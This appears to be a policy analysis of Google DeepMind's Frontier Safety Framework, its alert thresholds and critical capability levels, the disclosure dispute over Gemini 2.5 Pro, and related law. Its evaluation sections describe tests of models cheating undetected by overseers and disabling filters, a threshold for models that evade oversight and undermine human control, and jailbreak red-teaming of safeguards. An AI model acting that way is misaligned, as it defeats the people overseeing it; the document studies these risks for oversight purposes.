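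The accusation under paragraph I is therefore more serious than the one under paragraph VIII, but harder to prove. On paragraph VIII, Google plainly failed for months to answer a simple question about governments. Whether it also failed to assess the model properly depends on which internal tests it ran before 25 March, when the private testers started, and how much discretion the phrase "as appropriate" allows. The text of the commitments helps answer only the last of these questions.

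Another objection to the letter is that it focuses on the wrong moment, public release. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and if most of the danger arises then, a report on release day is already late. The companies accepted part of this point in Seoul, since paragraph I of their commitments there covers the periods before and during training "as appropriate". But a rule tied to public release has the advantage that outsiders can check it, because they can see when a model becomes public but usually not when a company starts using it internally.

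### After the letter

Google answered the accusations through the press. PauseAI UK asked Hassabis for a response and "concrete actions". It was still adding new signatures to its page for the letter after August, but the page records no reply from him.

The government had already avoided saying whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. On 2 July 2025, eight weeks before the letter, an MP asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that UK AISI was still in discussions with the major developers, and she welcomed Google's recent work on its framework. According to the same source, she had given the same answer a few days earlier to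 an MP who asked whether the government would raise the matter with Google.

Miller wanted legislation and told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working". Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary when the letter came out, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

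When Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, on 18 November 2025, it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers the same day, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had waited five months for the testers' names. Naming them at launch met part of the letter's third demand. Google may have acted because of the letter, but journalists had also been pressing it on this point since April.

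Google also wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was "releasing Gemini 3 Pro in preview" and making it available that day across several products. Google still used "preview", a label for early versions, but called the preview a release. It gave safety testers access to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode before giving it to paying subscribers.

UK AISI also seems to have had access to Gemini 3 before its release. In January 2026, an MP asked whether other developers had given the institute the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister answering, neither confirmed nor corrected the premise. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

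His answer gives Google some excuse for its silence in April 2025, since UK AISI might also have preferred discretion. But Google disclosed the institute's access in August without apparent harm, and even a minister has disclosed such access. In June 2026, the minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

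Google and the government had meanwhile grown closer. On 11 December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), on cooperation in science and AI security. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI the same day. Baroness Lloyd, who speaks for the government in the Lords, described the memorandum as "non-binding", which makes it another voluntary arrangement like those the parliamentarians accused Google of breaking. She later said that the company would exchange more technical information with the institute about what frontier models can do and about emerging security risks. Parallel Parliament records both statements.

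The House of Commons science committee has also asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough or whether it is considering new legal requirements. The committee wrote in response to a separate incident, not the Gemini letter.

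## What the framework requires when a model reaches an alert threshold

In all four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google has promised to draw up a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Readers disagree about whether the plan must include safeguards, and the answer depends partly on the version, because Google rewrote the relevant passages each time. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google published the four versions in 23 months, and version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026.

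### Two sentences in version 1.0

In version 1.0, of May 2024, Google DeepMind described the same step in two ways. In the section on mitigations, it wrote that it would "formulate a response plan" when a model reached its "evaluation thresholds" (later called alert thresholds). Two pages later, introducing its list of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), it wrote that it would "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds". The second statement requires safeguards at the alert threshold, before the model has reached the CCL, whereas the first requires only a plan.

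The second sentence is the best evidence in any version for the view that an alert requires safeguards, because it contains no "may" and no exception for a model still far from danger. Google DeepMind (2024) also described the step as "applying a mitigation plan" in its announcement of the framework, which suggests that the company expected the plan to consist of safeguards.

But this requirement depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". Google had set out five levels of security and four levels of deployment mitigations, starting with ordinary industry practice at level 0, but had left the work of matching them to CCLs for the future. It could therefore have argued that its existing safeguards were appropriate for a model that had only just set off an alert.

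If a model reached the alert thresholds before the right safeguards were ready, Google said it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. The aim was that no model should reach a CCL without adequate security, and that Google should not deploy a model at a CCL without adequate deployment mitigations. So the deadline for the safeguards was the CCL rather than the alert threshold, and Google could use more precise tests to give itself more time to prepare them.

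Together, these passages suggest that safeguards are the normal response to an alert in version 1.0, with a pause or better testing as the fallback. It is less clear how firmly Google meant this, since it called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it only by early 2025, by which time it had nearly finished the next version.

### What Google changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google DeepMind replaced the sentence about applying mitigations to models that reach the thresholds with a statement that mitigations would be "central to most response plans". This implies that some plans can do without them. Google's example is a model that remains "quite distant" from a CCL, for which the plan may involve extra assessments to flag when stronger safeguards may be needed. Google did not say how far "quite distant" is.

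Version 2.0 also weakened the language about a pause. Under version 1.0, Google "would" hold a model back or add protocols if its safeguards were not ready. Under version 2.0, Google first had to judge that the readily available safeguards might not be enough, and then the plan "may involve" a pause.

Version 2.0 was stricter about who decides on the response plan. Google wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve it, and named three candidates: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. All three are internal, and Google did not assign the job to any one of them, but an outsider could at least ask which council had approved the plan for a given model, and when.

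In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about a pause, the three councils, and any statement that someone must approve the response plan. It kept the phrase "central to most response plans" and the option of further testing for a model that is still far from a critical capability level.

Removing the pause sentence matters less for a model at a CCL, because Google has to approve a safety case before deploying it. It matters more for a model between the alert threshold and the CCL, because a model below every CCL poses an acceptable level of severe risk under the acceptance rule that Google added in the same version. Google can still delay such a model, but it no longer tells the public that an alert might be a reason to do so.

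The CCLs were also changing, and an alert is meaningful only in relation to the CCL above it. For help with severe cyberattacks, the threshold in version 1.0 was enabling an amateur to carry one out. In version 2.0 it was a tenfold cut in costs compared with the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0 it has been enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment.

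A reasonable argument for the new definition is that a smaller saving on a common and destructive attack could do much more harm than a tenfold saving on one that nobody wants to carry out. But outsiders could at least try to test a claim about a factor of ten. Google has put no number on "severe scale", so they have less to check when it reports that a model is above the alert threshold and below the CCL.

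### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 (April 2026) has a second kind of threshold below the CCL, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is easy to confuse with the alert threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the independent commentary, explains that an alert threshold is a sign that a model may be approaching a CCL, while a TCL is a level of danger in its own right.

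When a model reaches an alert threshold, the framework requires only a closer look and a response plan. When a model reaches a TCL, by contrast, Google must assess the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), and an internal governance function must find that risk acceptable before external deployment. Reaching a TCL does not require a safety case.

Google DeepMind defined two TCLs. The first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, has nearly the same wording as the CBRN CCL, except that the harm is "significant but not severe". The commentary's objection is that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Google evidently considers the distinction workable, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two levels separately.

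A model reaches the second TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Almost the same definition appeared earlier, in version 2.0, as a CCL called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as the matching safeguard. In version 3.0, Google kept it as a CCL but called it "illustrative only" and attached no acceptance criteria.

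Google has therefore moved this danger down a rank, from severe to significant, but has given it a firmer procedure than version 3.0 did. Google says it will periodically assess the risks of a model at the new TCL, including those from risky uses inside the company. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring. The higher level in versions 2.0 and 3.0, for models whose scheming could escape the monitor, has no direct successor.

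Google has not set a TCL for cyberattacks, though it says it may add TCLs for other risks. The new tier therefore adds no protections for a model that reaches the cyber alert threshold but not the cyber CCL.

Version 3.1 also changed the timing of risk assessments, which bears on the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In version 3.0, Google promised a risk assessment "for" the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It now promises one "prior to" that deployment, and it defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google. Google may skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, but it describes these as small, private releases to particular groups, so a free public release would not qualify, even if it were labeled "experimental".

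### What a critical level triggers

Google tightened its rules for models that reach a CCL while loosening its rules for alerts. Version 1.0 of the framework placed safety cases at the third of its four deployment levels and did not tie that level to any CCL. From version 2.0, every misuse CCL required a safety case, and a governance body had to approve it before general availability. "General availability" may not cover experimental releases, so under version 2.0 Google could arguably have released a model at a CCL as an experiment before anyone had approved its safety case.

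It closed this gap in version 3.0, where the approval has to come before any "external" deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, Google also required a safety case before large-scale use inside the company, since such a model could do damage without ever reaching a customer. (Version 3.1 refers to "high-risk" internal use instead of large-scale use.)

A model at a CCL also needs its weights protected. In versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, Google recommended level 2 on RAND's scale for the CBRN and cyber CCLs. Version 3.1 raised this to Google's own "Security Level 2+". This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and a 24-hour response team. For a model that could fully automate the work of a Google research team on AI capabilities, Google recommends level 4.

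These security levels are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google can apply lower ones in several cases. Since version 3.0 of the framework, it can accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, in which case the weights would no longer need to be secured.

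The comparison with other developers has become looser. In version 2.0, Google could lower the security level if its model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0, the comparison is with public models "that have weaker security applied", so a rival's weaker security can now justify lowering Google's own. Google may make the same comparison in a safety case.

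The argument for this is about marginal risk. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding Gemini protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the other model stays available and easy to misuse. Its developer might fix it next month, leaving Google's model as the easier one to misuse. And if every company reasons this way, the most careless developer sets the standard for all of them. Google's example for safety cases at least specifies a "non-Google" model, so the company can't obviously excuse a new Gemini by pointing to an old one.

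Google removed a large escape clause from version 2.0 of the framework, which said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. From version 3.0, Google instead argues for joint action, saying only that the safeguards will protect society if everyone uses them. Under version 3.0, a model at a CCL was acceptable "if, for example," it met certain criteria, which left room for unlisted grounds. Google made this rule slightly firmer in version 3.1 by removing the words "for example".

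### One model under four versions

The scale from the first section, with the alert at 100 units and the CCL at 600, illustrates the effect of these edits. Suppose a model sets off the alert when Google tests it for cyberattack skills. Google then studies the model more closely and might put it at 150 units, a quarter of the CCL, or at 620, which is past the CCL.

| Version | Google judges the model distant (150) | Google judges it at the CCL (620) |
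|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Plan and "appropriate" mitigations. If these are not ready, a pause or additional protocols such as better tests | No deployment without "appropriate" mitigations, at a level Google has yet to choose |
| 2.0 | Plan that an internal body approves. It may consist of more testing | Approved safety case before general availability. Recommended security level 2 |
| 3.0 | Plan with no stated approver. It may consist of more testing, and Google may release the model | Approved safety case before any external deployment. Recommended security level 2 |
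| 3.1 | Plan with no stated approver. It may include moving the alert threshold, and Google may release the model | As in 3.0, within a wider assessment of residual risk. Recommended security level 2+ |

The judgement between the two columns matters much more under version 3.1 than it did under version 1.0, when Google had promised some safeguards in both cases. If Google now puts the model at 150 when it is really at 620, the public gets the model without a safety case. Google makes this judgement itself and has a commercial interest in the lower figure.

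The table also leaves out the case where Google places the model at 540, just short of the CCL. Such a model is hardly "distant", so Google's exception for plans without mitigations shouldn't apply, and the response plan should contain safeguards. But under the acceptance rule in versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google may release the model because it is still below the CCL, and neither version requires the planned safeguards to be working by then.

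### Safeguards or only a plan

Several summaries of the framework suggest that an alert requires safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares three early frameworks, including Google's. It says they prescribe security and deployment mitigations when a model *approaches* a dangerous level. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison from 2025, says Google's response plan "involves applying the predetermined mitigation measures". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day Google published version 3.0 that mitigations had to come before systems crossed "dangerous boundaries".

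An early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare its safeguards, which supports these readers' interpretation. Google encourages the same impression. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company continues to apply mitigations before models reach particular CCLs, as part of its standard approach to development.

The summaries simplify the text, though. METR was describing three companies at once. The 2025 comparison lists the possible pause and the approval before general deployment, so it evidently covers version 2.0, but it omits the word "most". "Predetermined" is also not quite right, because Google wrote that it would tailor deployment mitigations to each risk. Flynn and colleagues say that Google applies safeguards early, but they are describing a practice that covers all its models. A model could therefore have those ordinary safeguards before the alert and get nothing further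 after it.

Zach Stein-Perlman criticized the framework the day after version 1.0 came out, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024). He pointed out that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He wrote that Google had not yet connected its mitigations to test results or any other trigger, and that the framework was too imprecise for anyone to commit to. He slightly overstated his case, since he did not discuss the sentence in which Google said it would apply mitigations to models that reach the thresholds. But he was right that nobody could tell which mitigations Google meant.

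In August 2024, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that commentators had "accurately" observed that the framework contained no commitments. They explained that the science was at an early stage and best practice would have to change. One reader replied that this was alarming in a company trying to build human-level AI, and called the framework a list of vague IOUs, quoting its promise to "formulate a response plan".

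Rohin Shah, who helped write versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, seems to have become more sceptical of commitments since then. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he argued that people who work on AI safety should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations and put more effort into expert oversight. He was talking about the field in general, not alert thresholds, but if he puts little weight on commitments, that is a reason to be cautious about reading unstated ones into the framework.

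The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, has also described the duty in a way that fits the plan-only view. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) ties additional safeguards to thresholds that models "have achieved". It also refers to a point at which a model may need "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", which allows a developer to respond with assessments alone.

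The plan-only view matches the wording of version 2.0 and every later version. Google has to assess the model, write a plan and carry it out, but if the model is far from a CCL, Google can comply without adding any safeguards. The other view was right about version 1.0, and it still has some merit for a model close to a CCL, because Google has described plans without mitigations only for distant models. A critic who says that Google broke its framework by releasing a model over the alert threshold therefore has to show that the model was at or close to the CCL and that Google took no appropriate action.

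A glossary definition that Google added in version 3.1 further supports the plan-only view, stating that response plans exist "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". On that reading, the plan is mainly about future models, and Google may release the model that triggered the alert unchanged. The glossary also refers to reaching a "new" alert threshold, so Google might argue that a second model over the same threshold needs no new plan. The main text has no such limit, and it says that mitigations will be central to most plans, which would be odd if plans had no bearing on the current model.

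Google has sometimes done more than the minimum. It reported in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and that the company continued "to deploy mitigations in this domain", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

### A threshold that can move

Google has been able to adjust its alert thresholds since version 2.0 of the framework, but at first the only stated reason for doing so was that progress had become too fast for the safety buffer to remain adequate. The natural adjustment in that case is to lower the threshold so that models reach it sooner. Version 3.1 keeps this provision and replaces the option of further testing with a second provision for adjusting thresholds. If a model reaches the threshold but Google finds its risks acceptable and the model still well short of the CCL, Google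 can respond by "updating the alert threshold" to keep the safety buffer suitable. The obvious update in this case is to raise the threshold, since Google has decided that the model crossed it too early.

There are good reasons to want this. Google sets a threshold by predicting how test scores relate to real danger, and it can get the prediction wrong. For example, a model may do well on hacking exercises because they are easier than real attacks. Once one model has crossed the threshold, all its more capable successors will probably cross it too, so further alerts would give Google very little information.

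How high Google can safely set the alert threshold depends on how often it tests. The alert at 100 suits a sixfold interval between tests. If Google tests at every doubling instead, it can raise the alert to 600 ÷ 2 = 300. A model at 290 would not trigger the alert, but the next test would come at 580, before the model reaches 600.

A higher threshold needs either more frequent tests or good evidence that capabilities are growing more slowly than expected. Google hasn't published a testing interval since version 1.0, so outsiders can't check whether a new threshold leaves a large enough safety margin.

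Google's definitions don't fit together very well here. According to the glossary, Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs, so a model that has crossed a threshold can't normally be "distant" from the CCL. Both descriptions can be true only if Google put the threshold in the wrong place. Google could reply that the new provision is meant for exactly this situation. But if a company wants to release a model that has crossed an alert threshold, it has an obvious motive to conclude that the threshold was wrong.

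The public could also lose information. Suppose a model scores 150 against an alert threshold of 100, and Google then raises the threshold to 300. If the next model scores 250, Google could truthfully report that it is below the alert threshold, although it is considerably more dangerous than the model that set off the alert. A reader comparing the two model cards would conclude that the risk had fallen.

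Google could address much of this by publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, and by having someone outside the product's chain of command approve the change. It has not promised to do either. According to the independent commentary on version 3.1, the governance section does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Under version 2.0, one of the named councils would at least have had to approve the plan that moved the threshold.

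A better design would keep the first alert threshold and add a second one closer to the CCL. Google would then know whether a model was at 150 or 550, and the public would still learn that it had passed the first threshold.

### When the promise became a legal duty

Until recently, Google risked little more than bad publicity if it departed from its framework. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

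SB 53 still lets developers write the rules they must follow. They have to describe how they set capability thresholds and apply mitigations based on their assessments, but the law does not specify which threshold should trigger which safeguard. According to the commentary on version 3.1, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, and Google does not appear to have done so. If that is right, Google is bound by the Frontier Safety Framework itself.

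The framework's exact wording therefore matters legally. Google says that it "will" assess a model that reaches an alert threshold, so skipping the assessment would look like a violation. Leaving an updated alert threshold out of a plan would not be one, because Google says only that a plan "may" include it. A prosecutor would have particular trouble with the statement that mitigations are "central to most response plans", because a single plan without them is consistent with it. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since they can be penalized for breaking whatever they promise.

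SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google's framework mentions that alert thresholds exist but does not include them, so Google could probably raise one without triggering this duty. Google could not legally lie about the change, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework.

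SB 53 is much clearer about when a developer must report. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This is close to what the sixty parliamentarians asked Google for in 2025. None of the four versions of Google's framework contains such a deadline or any promise to publish test results.

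If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, a report 34 days after release would have been late, unless releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental did not count as deployment. The law does not treat access as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have relied on that exclusion for a few hundred testers, but not plausibly for hundreds of millions of free users.

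Google has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but which developers can use to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to adopt and follow a safety framework and to give the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They may send the full report up to 15 working days later if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim one. They need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

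The code also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring action on an alert. Signatories agree to take measures before going ahead if a model's risks are unacceptable, or if they can reasonably foresee that the risks soon will be. An alert threshold is meant to give almost the same warning. Google can argue that the alert may concern a later model, and that it considers any model below the CCL acceptable. That argument is weaker when Google is updating the same model, because it treats all versions from one original training run as a single model. If that model has set off an alert and Google plans to keep improving it, the AI Office could reasonably ask what safeguards will be ready when it reaches the CCL.

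## The first two alerts: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google reported its first two alerts in 2025, under version 2.0 of the framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it was still below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had already reached the CCL for CBRN threats, so it added safeguards before the launch.

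### Gemini 2.5 Pro in four risk areas

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangers in four areas: CBRN threats, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. In its June technical report, Google concluded that the model had reached no CCL and only one alert threshold, for Cyber uplift level 1.

The alert concerned the version the public had been using since 25 March. In the 9 May model card, Google listed its findings on the newer "05-06" version as separate updates, and the alert is in the older text around them. Google therefore almost certainly first disclosed the alert in the revision that PauseAI dates to 28 April, 34 days after the release. The latest possible date is 9 May, 45 days after the release.

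To assess CBRN threats, Google used multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice tests, but Google uses these tests mainly to rule out danger. A model that can't answer them probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but one that answers them well may still be unable to help with the practical work. As scores rise, the tests become less useful for showing that a model is safe.

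Google therefore based its conclusion largely on the model's answers to the open-ended questions, which specialists graded. The specialists found many of them detailed and accurate, and a few potentially usable. But the model did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the most difficult stages, so Google judged it below the CCL.

Google also summarised the work of outside testers in the June report. One group of specialists posed as attackers and tried to draw up a workable plan with the model's help, but found its steps too general for a malicious actor to use. Another group, which covered radiological and nuclear risks, found the answers accurate but short on technical detail.

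These outside groups worked mainly on the "05-06" version, which Google released six weeks after the model first became public, and did not test the final version. If the groups include the companies that Google later named to TIME, they probably did much of their work after the March release.

Google gave the model five machine-learning research tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. Its best solutions achieved between 50 and 125 per cent of the scores of the best expert-written solutions, which was still below Google's alert threshold.

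Google split its deceptive-alignment tests into stealth and situational awareness. In one stealth task, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't notice. In one situational-awareness task, it has to realise that it must switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tasks, with success rates similar to those of humans, but only two of the eleven situational-awareness tasks. Google concluded that the model often failed to work out its situation or find a credible strategy.

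### The hacking tests

All of Google's cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. Google rated a challenge easy if it expected solving it to take a college student, medium if a graduate student, and hard if an experienced security professional.

It used two sets of tests. The older autonomous offence suite measures whether a model can carry out attacks by itself. A poor result is good evidence that the model can't automate a whole attack, but the model might still help a human attacker with a part of the job that the suite leaves out.

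Google built the newer key skills benchmark to fill this gap. Its staff studied real attacks, identified the skills they required, and matched 48 challenges from an outside vendor to four of those skills: gathering information about a target, writing hacking tools, using existing tools and avoiding detection. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) called the evaluation framework behind the benchmark the most comprehensive of its kind, covering every phase of an attack.

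The table shows how many challenges the models solved, according to the documents that Google published in May, June and August.

| Challenges | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version (May card) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, versions up to 5 June (June report) | Deep Think (August card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence, easy | 75 of 76 | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomous offence, medium | 10 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
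| Autonomous offence, hard | 1 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The autonomous offence suite had become largely uninformative. Google wrote that the suite's easy and medium challenges were now too easy for the model and the hard ones were still too difficult, so scores barely changed between generations. On the key skills benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly outperformed Gemini 2.0, and Google called its performance on the hard challenges "surprisingly high".

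Deep Think was probably no worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at the hard challenges, although the last row apparently shows that it was. By August, Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder, and it found that Deep Think did better than the Gemini 2.5 Pro models on the revised set.

Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in several attempts, so the results depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about a 92 per cent chance in fifty (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

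Counting this way is sensible for a safety test, because a criminal can also keep trying. But Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each key skills challenge, and gave most of the comparison models only 10 to 30. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the extra attempts.

### How a score became an alert

Google did not publish the score that sets off the cyber alert. It said it used only the key skills benchmark to measure uplift, so the alert presumably came from that benchmark's results. Stein-Perlman, who had criticised version 1.0 of the framework, wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that solving four of the twelve hardest challenges had "apparently" triggered the alert.

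In the May card, Google explained the alert as a forecast that revisions of the model "in the next few months" might reach the CCL. In August, Google explained that security experts decide whether a model has reached the CCL by reviewing the scores and reading individual attempts. The alert threshold is a set test result, while the CCL requires a judgement about what that result means for real attacks.

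That judgement is difficult because the CCL is a tenfold cut in the cost or resources of a high-impact attack, and the size of that cut can't be worked out from a capture-the-flag score. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work. A model that does half of the work for free leaves 50 hours, which is only a twofold cut. For a tenfold cut, it must save 90 hours. A model could therefore be good at several stages of an attack and still be well below the CCL if people have to do the remaining stages by hand.

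This makes it plausible that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL, but Google did not publish an estimate of costs or hours. Google's main argument was that the model still struggled with hard challenges. It wrote that the model struggled with "most" of them in May, when it had solved four of the twelve, and with "many" in June, when it had solved six. Google did not say how many solved challenges would have led it to conclude that the model had reached the CCL.

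A hurried reader could miss the alert because Google's summary table has no column for alerts. It does have a column for whether the model reached each CCL, with a cross in every row. AI Agent Index's *Gemini*, an entry in a database of AI agents, likewise records that Google found the model below the cyber CCLs and does not mention the alert.

### The plan for cyberattacks

In May, Google said it was "putting in place" a response plan, which included testing models more often and speeding up its work on mitigations. It was still putting the plan in place in June, according to the technical report.

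Google did at least some of the additional testing. It repeated part of the cyber tests on the "05-06" version, which solved 5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark, about the same as the March version. In the June report, Google also covered later versions and said that none had reached the CCL in the additional tests.

Google disclosed less about the safeguards. It did not say in May or June which ones it was preparing, when they would be ready or how they would differ from existing ones. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that the company had "deployed mitigations" for the cyber risk and was still testing more often. It did not describe these mitigations or say whether they also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

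So the plan involved more than further testing, but the public had been using a model above the alert threshold for about four months before Google reported deploying the safeguards. Version 2.0 of the framework did not clearly prohibit this. Google judged the model to be below the CCL, and the framework required Google to draw up a plan but set no deadline for carrying it out.

Version 2.0 did say that a corporate governance body would review and approve the plan. Google wrote in the May card that its Responsibility and Safety Council had made the release decisions, but not that the council or any other body had approved the cyber response plan. The approval may well have happened privately, but outsiders could not verify it.

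### The CBRN alert for Deep Think

Google had wanted extra time in May to test its Deep Think mode. When the mode launched in August, only AI Ultra subscribers could use it, in the Gemini app and with a daily limit on requests, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google gave a slower version, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to a select group of mathematicians and researchers.

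Google ran the full set of tests again on Deep Think instead of relying on its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under its testing rules, an exceptional jump in capability calls for a new assessment, and Google found "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

In the card, Google wrote that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the early alert threshold, and that "further study" was needed to determine whether it had also reached the CCL. In a later passage on safeguards, Google wrote more bluntly that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

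The Decoder wrote that the alert meant the model could provide enough technical knowledge to significantly help people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. That is close to Google's definition of the CCL. The alert is a weaker finding than reaching the CCL, which Google had neither confirmed nor ruled out.

Most of the evidence came from a new exercise in which fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, examined a few scenarios in depth. Google asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert.

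Google cautioned that carrying out such an attack is difficult, often fails, and requires restricted materials and specialised skills. Interim results from independent testers suggested that Deep Think planned better than earlier models but still made occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice, which limits its value to non-experts. Google had also tested the model without the safeguards later added, so the results describe the model's underlying knowledge rather than what subscribers could get from it.

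On the open-ended questions, Google reported almost the same limitation for both models, that they did not consistently or completely get a user through every key stage. Google concluded from this that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL, but it did not conclude the same about Deep Think, because the fifteen experts had found that Deep Think gave substantial help with some stages. The card raises a question about Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google did not address.

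Google did not report any such exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It might have passed comfortably, since Deep Think scored higher on every multiple-choice test and gave better answers to the open-ended questions. But Google found more cause for concern when it looked more closely, and it based its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro on the less thorough method.

### Safeguards at launch

Google launched Deep Think with several layers of protection against CBRN misuse:

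- Experts inside and outside the company identified the difficult steps on which a successful attack would depend, so that Google could concentrate its safeguards there.
- Controls in the model and in the surrounding software were meant to stop it from giving dangerous answers without blocking too many harmless ones.
- An automated system reviewed usage and flagged possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then examined the flagged conversations.
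- Google could restrict or close the accounts of people who seriously misused the model.
- Testers tried to get around these protections, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

Google ran the usage monitoring offline, separately from the live conversation. This let it use slower, more powerful checks, but they could not stop an answer before the user saw it. Google argued that building a CBRN weapon is a long process, so an attacker would need many conversations and have many chances to be noticed. The daily limit on requests strengthens this argument. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs only one missing piece of information, and controls that block an answer immediately matter most in that case.

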